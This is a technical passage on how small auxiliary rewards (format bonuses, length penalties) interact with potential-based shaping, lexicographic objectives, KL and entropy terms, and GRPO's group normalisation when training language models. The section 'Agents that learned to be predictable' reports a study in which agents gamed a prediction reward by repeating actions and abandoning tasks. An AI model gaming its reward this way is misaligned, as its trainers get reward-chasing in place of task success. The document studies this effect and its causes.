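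If the potential rises by 3 with each step toward the goal, a step forward earns 3 extra points and a step back loses 3. The round trip therefore still loses 2 points in total, the same as without the potential.

The general proof adds up the extra rewards over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, with the same discount, so they cancel:

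γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the actions were. This holds from any state onwards, so

Q_new(s, a) = Q_old(s, a) − Φ(s)

Shaping subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a state, so the order of the actions, the gaps between them and the set of optimal policies don't change. Klassen points out that the identity holds for every policy, so shaping preserves near-optimal policies too.

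For the same reason, shaping of this kind can't break a tie. Suppose there is no discounting and a designer gives a potential of 0.1 to every unfinished text that contains tags. The model gains 0.1 when it writes the tags and loses 0.1 when it finishes, so using tags adds nothing to its total reward. The designer could avoid this loss by also giving finished texts with tags a potential of 0.1, but the shaping would then be an ordinary format bonus, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

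Potential-based shaping is meant to make learning faster. Klassen notes that learning would be easy if the potential equalled the optimal value of each state, so a rough estimate of that value is a natural choice. For a text, the potential could be the estimated chance that an unfinished answer will end up correct. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with this shaping makes the same updates as one without it whose initial values are based on the potential. Shaping may therefore influence which of several tied policies a learner reaches, since the starting point can matter, but it does not make any of them better than the others.

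Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that any other added reward may lead to suboptimal policies unless one assumes more about the problem. (The course notes *Reward Shaping* call this a partial converse because it relies on an assumption about the possible transitions, and trace the original result to Porteus in 1975.) The size condition is an extra assumption of this kind, since it requires a value gap that the designer knows, or at least has chosen.

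A tie-breaker is sound if it selects only among policies that were already optimal, whereas potential-based shaping keeps all of them optimal. With no penalty, A and B are both optimal, and potential-based shaping keeps both. A penalty of 0.00002 keeps only B, while a penalty of 0.00006 selects C, which was not optimal before.

### Strict priority

A lexicographic objective expresses the purpose of a tie-breaker directly. It ranks policies by accuracy first, and by length only if their accuracy is equal. It needs no coefficient, and in the example it ranks B higher.

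Shakerinava and colleagues derive such objectives from assumptions about preferences. They start from the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility theory, which concern choices between lotteries, meaning options with uncertain outcomes:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
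- Independence: mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportion, does not change which one is better.
- Continuity: if q ranks between p and r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

Anyone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of a single number. A lexicographic order violates only continuity. In the train example, continuity would require some gamble between the tagged answer and a wrong answer to be exactly as good as the untagged answer. No such gamble exists, because any chance of a wrong answer, however small, makes the gamble worse than the untagged answer, and with no such chance it is strictly better. Hausner proved in 1954 that the other three axioms still lead to expected utility, but with a list of numbers compared in order.

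Shakerinava and colleagues extend this to sequences of events by adding an axiom of memorylessness. It says that past events don't affect preferences about what comes next, except for events after which nothing matters any more. The utility u of an event e followed by a sequence τ is then

u(e, τ) = r(e) + Γ(e) u(τ)

Here r(e) is a list of rewards, one for each aim, and Γ(e) is a matrix that replaces the usual discount factor. Γ(e) is lower triangular with positive numbers on the diagonal, so the future value of a higher-priority aim can affect a lower-priority one, but not the reverse. If the diagonal entries are below 1 and the problem is finite, some deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state, as in problems with a single reward.

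Constraints don't have this property. Suppose a designer asks for the fewest tokens with an average accuracy of at least 86 percent. The best solution is to choose randomly between B and C, using B a third of the time and C two thirds of the time, which averages 1,000 tokens. Shakerinava and colleagues note that a constrained problem may also have a different best policy for each distribution of starting states. They concede that strict priority suits only aims that nobody would trade off, and that such aims may be less common in practice.

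Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári published a reinforcement learning algorithm for strict priority in 1998, before this theory. Skalse and colleagues show that it is a special case of their method, with a tolerance of zero. Their method keeps a separate value estimate for each aim. It discards every action whose estimated primary value is more than the tolerance below the best, then does the same for the next aim among the remaining actions. After the last aim, it picks at random from the actions left.

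Suppose the estimated accuracies are 0.903 for A, 0.898 for B and 0.842 for C, and the difference between A and B is due to noise. With zero tolerance, only A remains, so length has no effect. A tolerance of 0.01 keeps A and B, and B wins on length. A tolerance of 0.07 keeps all three, and C wins on length.

The right tolerance depends on gaps that are usually unknown, but Skalse and colleagues prove a bound that doesn't require them. In the long run, the loss of primary value is at most τ/(1 − γ), where τ is the tolerance, because the policy can give up as much as τ at every step. With γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.001 can reduce primary value by up to 0.1. For an undiscounted answer of 4,000 tokens, a tolerance of 0.00001 per token could reduce it by up to 0.04.

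They also give a version for policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO. It improves the secondary reward under the condition that the primary objective stays within a small tolerance of the level it has reached. A multiplier enforces the condition, rising whenever the primary objective drops too low. Each update amounts to following a weighted sum of the objectives, with weights that the algorithm keeps adjusting. (Later work applies related ideas to language models.)

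Skalse and colleagues tested their lexicographic algorithms on three simulated control tasks, with safety as the primary aim and task reward as the secondary one. In a grid with unsafe squares, one of these algorithms was the safest method but earned no task reward. In dense traffic, every method incurred about the same collision cost as an agent acting at random, but the lexicographic algorithms increased their task reward. Skalse and colleagues regard this as failing gracefully. A language model that behaved the same way would learn to be brief or well formatted on problems it cannot solve.

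### Allowing some slack

Strict priority would write thousands of extra tokens to gain a hundredth of a percentage point. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, relax it by letting the designer set a slack δ, the amount of primary value that the policy may give up for the sake of lower aims. To keep the total loss within δ, their algorithm lets each single action fall short of the best by at most

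η = (1 − γ)δ

If every action uses its full allowance, the losses are η, γη, γ²η and so on, which add up to η/(1 − γ) = δ. Wray and colleagues present this as a worst-case guarantee, which designers can relax in practice.

Their main example is a car that can drive itself on main roads. When the driver is attentive, the first aim is a short journey and the second is less time spent driving while tired. A slack of 10 seconds in expected travel time allows small detours onto roads where the car can take over. If the discount factor is 0.99, each decision can waste at most 0.1 seconds. On road maps from ten cities, the lexicographic algorithm took about 1.1 to 4.4 times as long as a weighted sum on the same kind of processor. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein use the same framework to limit an agent's negative side effects. The agent learns a penalty for these effects from feedback, and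 the slack lets it give up some performance on the main task to avoid them.

Allowing a slack of 0.5 percentage points of accuracy on each prompt solves the problem of the easy and hard prompts. The model shortens its answers to easy prompts, which loses 0.2 points, and keeps its answers to hard prompts long, because shortening them would lose 2 points. However, the designer needs a good estimate of accuracy for each prompt and each style, whereas a per-token penalty needs only a token count.

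Slack also doesn't account for how much the secondary aim gains. Suppose strategy C used 1,900 tokens instead of 500. A slack of 0.07 would still select C, giving up six points of accuracy to save 100 tokens. A penalty per token would select C only above 0.0006, fifteen times the original threshold. The choice also changes abruptly under slack, switching from B to C in the original example when the slack reaches 0.06.

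### When a weighted sum gives the same policy

As the earlier comparison of policies showed, a small enough coefficient selects the lexicographic optimum when there are finitely many policies and the order of aims is fixed. Shakerinava and colleagues likewise accept that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. The difficulty is finding the coefficient. *Lexicographic multi-objective linear programming using grossone methodology* (2018) states in its abstract that searching for correct weights can be very time-consuming. Its grossone methodology avoids this search by calculating with infinitely large and infinitely small numbers.

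A weighted sum fails when there is no smallest gap to stay below. On a smooth accuracy curve that levels off at exactly L*, a lexicographic objective selects L*, but every positive length penalty selects a shorter length. The same problem arises when one coefficient has to work in environments the designer hasn't seen, because any of them could contain a smaller gap.

Sometimes a weighted sum also can't reproduce a rule with slack, whatever the coefficient. Suppose the example includes a fourth strategy with 86 percent accuracy and 1,600 tokens. A slack of 0.05 selects it because it is the shortest strategy within five points of the best. No penalty selects it, because B scores higher than it below 0.00004, C scores higher above 0.00004, and at exactly 0.00004 B and C both score 0.82 while it scores 0.796.

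Wray and colleagues prove that, even with no slack, there can be a lexicographic policy that no fixed weights reproduce. Their example has four states, in each of which the agent can stay or leave, and two rewards whose weights add up to 1. In one pair of states, the agent stays in both only if the first reward has a weight of exactly 1/3, where a tie allows it. In the other pair, that weight has to be exactly 2/3. The lexicographic policy stays in all four states, but no weight meets both conditions. The example works because the first reward takes priority in two of the states and the second takes priority in the other two. It therefore isn't evidence against a small format bonus or length penalty that comes second to correctness on every prompt.

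## How entropy and KL terms soften the jump

If the objective contains only reward, the optimal policy assigns zero probability to any answer that scores even a millionth of a point below the best one. Training objectives often add an entropy or KL term that penalizes concentrating all probability on the best answer. The optimal policy then changes smoothly with the reward, though a small change in reward can still shift it a lot.

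### Two terms that spread out probability

The entropy of a policy measures how evenly it spreads its choices over the possible answers y:

H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y)

The entropy H(π) is zero for a model that always gives the same answer and log m for one that picks evenly among m answers (all logarithms here are natural). Entropy regularisation adds α × H(π) to the expected reward, where α is called the temperature.

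The KL penalty, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, usually the model as it was before training:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The objective subtracts β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Suppose the reference model formats its answers correctly 10 percent of the time. A model that always does so, and is otherwise unchanged, has a divergence of log 10, or about 2.3. The switch lowers the objective by 0.023 at β = 0.01 and by 0.23 at β = 0.1. A format bonus of 0.05 outweighs the first penalty but not the second.

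Splitting the logarithm shows how the two terms are related:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y) log π_ref(y)

A KL penalty is an entropy bonus plus a reward for answers to which the reference model gives high probability. If the reference model gives every answer the same probability, that reward is constant and only the entropy bonus remains.

### The odds rule

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under a KL penalty in a few lines. The task is to maximise

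Σ π(y)R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

while the probabilities add up to 1. A Lagrange multiplier λ handles that condition. Setting the derivative for each answer to zero gives

R(y) − β(log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Since β and λ are the same for every answer, this rearranges to

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

The formula predates language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to control theory, where Todorov and Kappen obtained it independently in the 2000s, and to Ziebart's 2010 work on the entropy case. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution.

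Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes the normalising constant. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the resulting ratio to study which answers survive training. For two answers that differ only by a bonus b, the optimum multiplies the reference model's odds by

exp(b/β)

In the formatting example the reference odds are 1 to 9. If format makes no difference to correctness, a bonus of 0.05 has these effects:

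| β | Odds multiplied by | Correctly formatted answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.65 | 15.5% |
| 0.01 | 148 | 94% |
| 0.001 | 5 × 10²¹ | practically 100% |

The same bonus has a slight effect in the first row and a decisive one in the last, so whether a bonus is small depends on β. Cutting the bonus from 0.05 to 0.005 while β falls from 0.01 to 0.001 leaves the formatted share unchanged, because only the ratio of bonus to β matters. Raising that share from 10 to 90 percent takes a bonus of 4.4β, which is 0.44 at β = 0.1 but only 0.0044 at β = 0.001. GX-Chen and colleagues call 0.001 a commonly used value.

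Under a KL penalty, a tie-breaking reward must be several times the penalty coefficient β to have much effect. The value gap sets its upper limit.

The KL penalty also softens bad trades. With the three strategies from the length example, a length penalty of 0.00006 per token puts the less accurate strategy C ahead of B by 0.03. If the reference model uses B and C equally often and the model can control only its choice between them, it uses C for 57 percent of answers at β = 0.1 and for practically all of them at β = 0.001.

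### What GRPO's penalty actually targets

Summing over every possible text is infeasible, so training estimates the KL term from sampled answers. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) examines two common estimators, each placed either in the reward or directly in the training loss. Only one of the four combinations gives an unbiased gradient when the model trains on its own fresh samples. GRPO's usual version is one of the other three, so it does not optimise the objective from which the odds rule follows. Another combination gives a KL gradient that averages zero, so it adds noise but no effective penalty.

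GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may in effect penalise the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π_ref ‖ π). They give the optimum for that case too:

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is the number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Applied to the formatting example, this yields shares of 17, 82 and 98 percent instead of 15.5, 94 and practically 100. The change is less extreme, but the ratio of b to β still governs it.

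### A guarantee that rarely applies

Xu proves a general limit on how far the entropy-regularised optimum can move. In any state, the total variation distance between the policies for two rewards (Proposition 4.7) is at most

‖R₁ − R₂‖ / (2α(1 − γ))

The first main step of the proof is to show that, with the entropy term included, a change in the reward still moves the action values by at most 1/(1 − γ) times its size. The second uses the exponential formula by which the optimal policy turns these values into probabilities, which multiplies the bound by 1/(2α).

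With α = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound on total variation distance is 5,000 times the reward change. Total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative for reward changes above 0.0002. A format bonus of 0.05 is 250 times that threshold. When γ = 1, there is no bound.

Much of the slack in the limit comes from the factor 1/(1 − γ), which allows for a reward change that recurs at every later step. A bonus given once per answer doesn't recur, so if the whole answer counts as a single choice, the factor disappears and the limit is b/(2α). The same limit holds for a KL penalty with β in place of α, since the reference model only adds a fixed amount to each exponent. In the formatting example at β = 0.1, the limit allows a shift of 25 percentage points, while the actual shift is 5.5. At β = 0.01, the limit is again uninformative because it exceeds 100 points, but the policy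 does shift by 84 points, which shows that a continuous change can still be steep.

### The penalty has preferences of its own

When two answers earn equal rewards, the reference model's odds between them are multiplied by exp(0) = 1 and so don't change. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that this holds at every value of β. If 10 percent of the reference model's correct answers have tags, then 10 percent of the optimal policy's correct answers do too. Lowering β makes correct answers more common relative to wrong ones, but it doesn't raise the share of correct answers that have tags. The KL penalty therefore acts as a tie-breaker itself, favouring the answers that were already more likely under the reference model.

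An explicit bonus has to overcome the reference model's preference. Two answers become equally likely when the reward difference equals β times the difference in their log probabilities under the reference model. For a format with a 10 percent share, the break-even bonus is β log 9, or about 2.2β. At β = 0.04, any bonus below 0.088 leaves most answers unformatted. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this condition in a small simulation with two good answers, where the rarer one had the higher reward. They predicted that the trained policy's preference would flip at β ≈ 0.132, and it flipped between 0.15 and 0.10. Their training method uses the same condition to adjust the rewards of all sufficiently good answers by just enough to cancel the reference model's preference, so that the optimal policy makes them equally likely.

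Entropy regularisation breaks ties differently, by spreading probability evenly over individual texts, so it favours styles with more correct answers. If there are a thousand times as many correct long answers as correct short ones, the optimal policy without discounting gives long answers a thousand times as often. A length penalty of α log 1,000, or about 6.9α, per long answer would offset this.

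Real models may not keep the reference model's proportions even with a KL penalty. Dymetman argues that when a network cannot represent the exact optimum, a small β favours policies concentrated on a few valid answers, because any gain in validity outweighs the loss of variety. *ARMOR* (2026) reports a related asymmetry in language-model training, where raising β sharply reduced KL(π ‖ π_ref), the penalised quantity, but KL(π_ref ‖ π) fell much more slowly. This second divergence is large when a model has stopped giving answers that its reference gives, so the models had apparently kept some of the reference's answers and lost others.

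### What a larger coefficient costs

A larger α or β softens the response to every reward, including the primary one. Suppose the reference model solves a hard problem 1 percent of the time, and a correct answer earns 1 point. The optimal policy solves it 99.6 percent of the time at β = 0.1, but only 22 percent of the time at β = 0.3. Xu describes less decisive output as the drawback of entropy regularisation, and warns that answers with subtle errors can keep a noticeable share of the probability if their reward is barely lower than that of good answers.

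For text, an entropy bonus can reduce accuracy much more than a KL penalty does, because nearly all possible texts are wrong. If wrong texts outnumber right ones by 10¹⁰⁰ to 1, the optimal policy under an undiscounted entropy bonus with α = 0.01 is almost never right, because the reward multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(100), only about 10⁴³. A KL penalty avoids this because a trained reference model already assigns negligible probability to most of the wrong texts.

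*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested KL coefficients from 0.001 to 0.3 on a language model with half a billion parameters and compared them with replay, which retrains the model on correct solutions it found earlier. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as a checked answer.) On the MathIR task, a coefficient of 0.3 gave more varied solutions than replay, but the model solved 20.7 percent of problems at least once in eight attempts, against 81.6 percent with replay. On the PantryPlan task, the same coefficient gave more variety and slightly more success, 82.5 against 79.7 percent. The initial model's solutions were already highly varied on PantryPlan, so staying close to that model helped.

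### Finite training also smooths the jump

Even without either term, a training run of limited length responds gradually to a small bonus. Take two answers, each with its own adjustable score, or logit, and let p be the probability of the one that earns ε more. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, analyse plain policy gradient in this setting, where the push on a logit is again probability times lead over the average. The favoured answer leads the average by (1 − p)ε, so its logit rises at a rate of p(1 − p)ε. The other logit falls at the same rate. The log-odds, which are the difference between the two logits, therefore grow at a rate of

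2p(1 − p)ε

One unit of time is one update with a learning rate of 1, or a hundred updates with a rate of 0.01. Integrating from p = 0.5 to p = 0.99 gives about 54/ε units, where ε is the bonus. That is roughly 1,080 units for a bonus of 0.05 and 54,000 for a bonus of 0.001. Getting from 50 to 90 percent takes only 6.6/ε, and the remaining nine points take 47/ε, because the gradient shrinks as the other answer becomes rare.

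If every run stops after 1,000 units of training time, the final policy is a smooth function of the bonus. When the favoured answer starts at 50 percent probability, a bonus of 0.001 raises it to 62 percent, 0.01 to 94 percent and 0.1 to 99.5 percent. The exact optimum is 100 percent in all three cases.

Adding a KL penalty changes the rate to 2p(1 − p) × (b − βm), where b is the bonus and m is how far the log-odds have already moved from the reference model's. Movement stops when m = b/β, as the odds rule requires. In the formatting example with β = 0.001, that point is so close to certainty that training would take at least 1,200 units to reach 99 percent and more than 10,000 to reach 99.9. The number of unformatted answers that remain therefore depends on the length of the run and hardly at all on the penalty. Mei and colleagues prove that under plain policy gradient the gap to the optimum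 shrinks no faster than in proportion to 1/t, where t is time. Entropy regularisation makes convergence exponential, but to the softened policy rather than the one with the highest reward.

These calculations use exact gradients. With sampled rewards, noise can push the policy toward one of two near-tied answers before the bonus does. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) studies a continuous-time version of the same algorithm. With only two actions, a learning rate slightly below the reward gap is enough for good performance. When there are also many clearly worse actions, the two best actions gain probability unevenly as the others lose it, and the algorithm settles on one of the two at random unless the learning rate is on the order of the gap squared. For a gap of 0.01, that is about 0.0001, and at that rate a move from 50 to 99 percent would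 take some 54 million single-sample updates. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) shows that a learning rate small relative to the squared gap also suffices for ordinary discrete updates, but the proof that such a small rate can be necessary covers only the continuous version.

### Recent recipes often drop the KL term

Language-model developers disagree about whether the KL penalty is worth keeping. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls removing it common practice and reports that this allows freer updates without destabilising training or causing over-optimisation. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) also omits it and says recent large open systems have converged on that choice. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped it because the trained model and the reference model did not both fit in the memory of two GPUs.

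Other recipes use the KL penalty selectively. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects GRPO's biased estimate of KL divergence and sets the penalty's strength by domain, with a weak penalty or none for mathematics. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model with the penalty in the first stage, to stop the model drifting too far from its starting point. They removed it in the second because they expected it to restrict exploration needlessly.

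*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) sets β to 0.001 for grade-school mathematics, which makes a bonus of 0.05 overwhelming under the odds rule. For small models trained from scratch, it uses 0.04 but measures divergence from the model that produced the latest rollouts. Because that comparison model is replaced during training, the penalty limits how fast the model changes but does not tie it to its original behavior. Without the penalty, GRPO's error rose during training when the only reward came at the end of each rollout.

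If a recipe has no KL or entropy term, only the course of training softens the jump. Olmo 3 and Aryabhata 2 also leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so a bonus of 0.01 produces a 0.01 difference in advantage between a response that earns it and an otherwise equal one that doesn't.

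## How group normalisation enlarges small rewards

Standard GRPO divides each rollout's mean-centred reward by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When all the rollouts in a group tie on the primary reward, answers with a format bonus therefore get an advantage at least 2 higher than answers without it, whether the bonus is 0.1 or 0.0001 points.

### The coefficient cancels

Suppose a model gives four correct answers to one prompt, each worth 1 point minus a small penalty per 1,000 tokens.

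| Tokens | Reward with a penalty of 0.01 | Reward with a penalty of 0.0001 | Advantage in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.990 | 0.99990 | +1.34 |
| 1,200 | 0.988 | 0.99988 | +0.45 |
| 1,400 | 0.986 | 0.99986 | −0.45 |
| 1,600 | 0.984 | 0.99984 | −1.34 |

The smaller penalty makes every difference between the rewards a hundred times smaller. It also makes the standard deviation a hundred times smaller, so the ratio stays the same. In general, if all rollouts have the same primary reward and rollout i has length Lᵢ, a penalty of c per token gives

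Aᵢ = −c(Lᵢ − mean(L)) / (c × std(L)) = −(Lᵢ − mean(L)) / std(L)

and c has disappeared.

In a group with two right and two wrong answers, scored only for correctness, the right answers get a normalised reward of +1 and the wrong ones −1. The shortest answer in the table therefore gets more reinforcement for its length than a right answer in this group gets for its correctness.

Length still has an effect in the mixed group, but far less. Suppose one right and one wrong answer have 1,000 tokens, the other two have 1,600, and the penalty is 0.01 per 1,000 tokens. The two right answers then get advantages of 1.006 and 0.994, a difference of 0.012. In the all-correct group, the same 600 tokens make a difference of 2.68, more than 200 times as much. Cutting the penalty to 0.0001 per 1,000 tokens reduces the difference in the mixed group to 0.00012 but leaves it at 2.68 in the all-correct group.

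All-correct groups are common once a model is good at its task, and under a reward for correctness alone they contribute nothing to the update. If the designer adds a length penalty of almost any size, each of these groups contributes advantages as large as those of a mixed group, and those advantages depend only on length.

### Tiny bonuses work fast

The division also removes the slowness that protected a model from very small rewards. In the earlier calculation with two answers, one of which earns ε more, the log-odds grew at a rate of 2p(1 − p)ε, where p is the probability of the favoured answer. The standard deviation of the reward is ε√(p(1 − p)). Dividing by it gives a rate of

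2√(p(1 − p))

which doesn't contain ε. Moving from 50 to 99 percent now takes about 10 units of training time. Without the division it took 54/ε units, or 54,000 for a bonus of 0.001. The figure of 10 assumes that the algorithm knows the exact standard deviation. With groups of eight, more and more groups contain only the favoured answer as it takes over, and those groups have no effect, so the move takes a little over 20 units. That figure doesn't depend on ε either.

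The division can reverse the direction of training. In the earlier example, the model gave plain correct answers 80 percent of the time, tagged correct answers 10 percent and wrong answers 10 percent. Without the division, training at first favoured the plain answer, despite a bonus of 0.01 for tags. Under GRPO with groups of eight, 43 percent of groups contain no wrong answer at the start, and in those groups the division scales the bonus up to the size of a full reward. Averaged over all groups, the tagged answer gets a push of about 0.12 and the plain one about 0.09, so training moves towards tags from the first step.

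A KL penalty offers less protection than the odds rule suggests. GRPO subtracts the penalty in the loss, after it has normalised the rewards, so the division enlarges the bonus but not the penalty. In the formatting example at β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.05 raised the share of correctly formatted answers only from 10 to 15.5 percent. If all the answers are correct and GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the two forces balance when the log-odds have moved by

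1 / (β√(p(1 − p)))

This is at least 2/β, or 20 at β = 0.1, so practically every answer ends up formatted. The condition doesn't depend on the size of the bonus.

### When the coefficient still matters

The small constant that many implementations add to the standard deviation creates one exception. With a constant of 0.000001, a common default, the advantages of ±1.34 in the table shrink to ±1.28 at a penalty of 0.0001 per 1,000 tokens, and to ±0.25 at a penalty of 0.000001. For penalties far below that, the advantage is again proportional to the coefficient, but a designer would rarely choose a penalty that small.

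The more important exception occurs when rewards within the group also vary for another reason. A single wrong answer among eight raises the standard deviation to 0.33, and an even split raises it to 0.5, so in mixed groups of eight the division only doubles or triples the coefficient of a small auxiliary reward. The other source of variation can also be a second auxiliary reward. If all the answers are correct but differ in both format and length, halving both coefficients changes nothing, but halving one shifts the balance between the two rewards.

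Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, derive the same cancellation for a penalty on the text that a reasoning model writes after it first reaches its final answer. They warn that adjusting the penalty coefficient may have little effect in groups where every answer is correct but some are wordy. Their GRPO runs show that the coefficient can still matter over a whole run. After 250 steps, a penalty of 0.0002 per redundant token gave 4.0 percent higher accuracy than one of 0.0005, and a 4.4 percent smaller cut in length. Groups with both correct and wrong answers can explain the difference. The redundant part averaged about 1,400 tokens before training, so a typical correct answer earned 0.72 with the lower penalty and 0.30 with the higher one, while a wrong answer earned 0.

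### A negligible penalty can outweigh a real gap

The size condition, c × ΔX < g, concerns only which policy has the highest total reward, and GRPO's normalised update doesn't always move towards that policy.

Suppose long answers to a prompt are always right but lose 0.0001 points each, while short answers are right 90 percent of the time and lose nothing. Long answers have a much higher expected reward, 0.9999 against 0.9. Consider groups of eight with four answers of each kind.

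- In 66 percent of groups, all eight answers are right. Only the penalty separates them, so short answers get +1 and long ones −1, a lead of 2 for the short answers.
- In 29 percent, one short answer is wrong. On average, the short answers then trail the long ones by 0.76.
- In the other 5 percent, at least two short answers are wrong, and the short answers trail by 1.2 or more.

Averaged over all groups, short answers score about 1.0 higher, so training makes them more common. This remains true until their accuracy falls to about 75 percent. Without the division, short answers score 0.1 lower on average, and training makes them rarer.

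The distortion comes from small groups. With 32 answers of each kind, only 3 percent of groups have all their answers right, and the update favours long answers again. Most language-model training uses 4 to 16 rollouts per prompt, so groups with all their answers right are common.

### Agents that learned to be predictable

The most extensive experiments on this effect concern the opposite kind of tie, in which every rollout fails. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) lists 74 training runs, most on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. Wang registered predictions before the runs finished. The models were from the Qwen3 family and had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. An agent had up to 50 steps to complete a task and earned 10 points for success and 0 for failure.

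The agent also predicted what it would observe after each step, and a program scored the prediction Φ between 0 and 1. Each step earned λ times the change in that score, with λ usually set to 0.1. As in potential-based shaping, the intermediate scores cancel, so the prediction reward for a whole episode is at most 0.1 points, a hundredth of the reward for success. (The guarantee of Ng and colleagues doesn't cover this reward, because the score depends on the agent's own predictions.)

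The prediction reward nevertheless destroyed the agents' performance. The 4-billion-parameter model finished training with a success rate of 1.0 percent, compared with 49.5 percent without the reward. A collapsed agent predicted its next observation perfectly and completed no tasks. When Wang replayed a collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent, it mostly repeated its previous action and visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy one. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle: if minds minimise surprise, as some theories hold, why don't people settle in a dark, empty room, where nothing unexpected happens?

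The explanation starts from the many groups in which every attempt fails. Wang writes the total reward of such an attempt as

Rᵢ = C + λsᵢ − pᵢ

where C is the shared score for failing, sᵢ the accumulated prediction score and pᵢ a small penalty for invalid actions. If the prediction term accounts for most of the spread, the advantage approaches

(sᵢ − mean(s)) / std(s)

and λ cancels. If the penalty accounts for most of it, the advantage depends on the penalty alone, and λ is again absent. Only when the two spreads are similar in size does λ matter.

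Enlarging the prediction reward makes predictable behaviour more common, which leads to fewer successes and so to more groups in which every attempt fails. In one run, the share of such groups rose from 50–60 percent to 100 percent and stayed there, at which point the reward for success had no effect on training.

The training software enlarged small rewards more than in the four-answer example because it pooled every step of all four attempts, up to 200 values, before dividing by the standard deviation. The furthest a value can lie from the mean is 1.5 standard deviations in a group of four, and about 14 in a group of 200. Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9 in either direction. The cancellation over a whole episode gave no protection because the software normalised the rewards of single steps and never used their sum.

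In three runs with the coefficient λ set to 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the largest advantages were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, and the final success rates were 1.0, 0.0 and 1.0 percent. Reducing λ tenfold made no visible difference to either measure.

Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought the success rate to 51.6 percent, about the same as the baseline's 49.5 percent. A run with neither the division nor the prediction reward reached 52.6 percent, so the prediction reward itself did not improve the success rate. The division had to be removed early, because when Wang removed it from a run that had already collapsed, the agent failed every evaluation over the next 50 training steps.

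Results from other algorithms support the same explanation. PPO and two methods that don't divide by a group's standard deviation, RLOO and REINFORCE++, all trained with the prediction reward without collapsing. GiGPO, which groups rollouts differently but keeps that division, collapsed.

### Which rewards are dangerous

Wang proposes that the danger of an added reward depends on how long differences in that reward dominate the advantage within a group. If every rollout soon earns the same amount of the added reward, group normalisation has no differences in it to enlarge.

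Further runs tested this criterion, with mixed results. In one, the agent earned a reward for stating high confidence, and soon stated it every time. Under the criterion, this run should not have collapsed, and it did not, although its success rate in a larger final test was 38.6 percent, below the 44.1 percent average of three baseline runs. In another, Wang replaced the prediction reward with random numbers that varied just as much. The success rate fell to 23.4 percent but not to zero. Wang concludes that a complete collapse also requires a reward that the agent can increase through its own behaviour. Two other rewards met both conditions without causing a complete collapse, so even together the conditions are not sufficient.

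The criterion distinguishes format bonuses from length penalties. A format bonus stops varying once every answer has the right format, so its enlarged effect should end then. Lengths always differ a little, so a length penalty can keep pushing for shorter answers indefinitely. Wang tested neither of these rewards, but every baseline run included a small penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions. The division enlarged this penalty in groups that failed entirely, yet it did no visible harm, and none of those runs collapsed. Whether enlargement is harmful therefore depends on the behaviour that the reward favours.

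These results call for caution because Wang worked alone, used one family of models and ran most configurations with a single random seed. The baseline's success rate varied by about eight percentage points between three seeds, so the smaller differences may be chance, but a fall from about 50 percent to almost zero cannot be. The runs also used a quarter of the usual training budget. Most importantly, the collapse arose in groups where every attempt failed, in tasks that give a reward at each step. A length penalty among correct answers to a mathematics problem involves the same algebra, but there the model is choosing between ways of succeeding, so the damage may be much milder.

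### Correct answers with negative advantages

A different problem arises in mixed groups, where a length penalty can give a correct answer a negative advantage. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with six answers, three right and three wrong. Under correctness alone, each right answer has an advantage of +1. A length penalty on the right answers changes the six rewards to 0.73, 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0 and 0. The third right answer, which has 4,000 tokens, now has an advantage of about −0.17, so training makes it less likely.

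The reward of 0.2 gets a negative advantage because the group's mean reward, 0.255, is subtracted from it. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantage would still be negative, at −0.055. Li and colleagues point out that RLOO and similar methods have the same flaw, because they also compare right and wrong answers with one shared average.

A small penalty usually can't cause this in a mixed group. If k of G answers are right and only one of the right answers is penalised, its advantage becomes negative when the penalty exceeds

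(G − k) / (G − 1)

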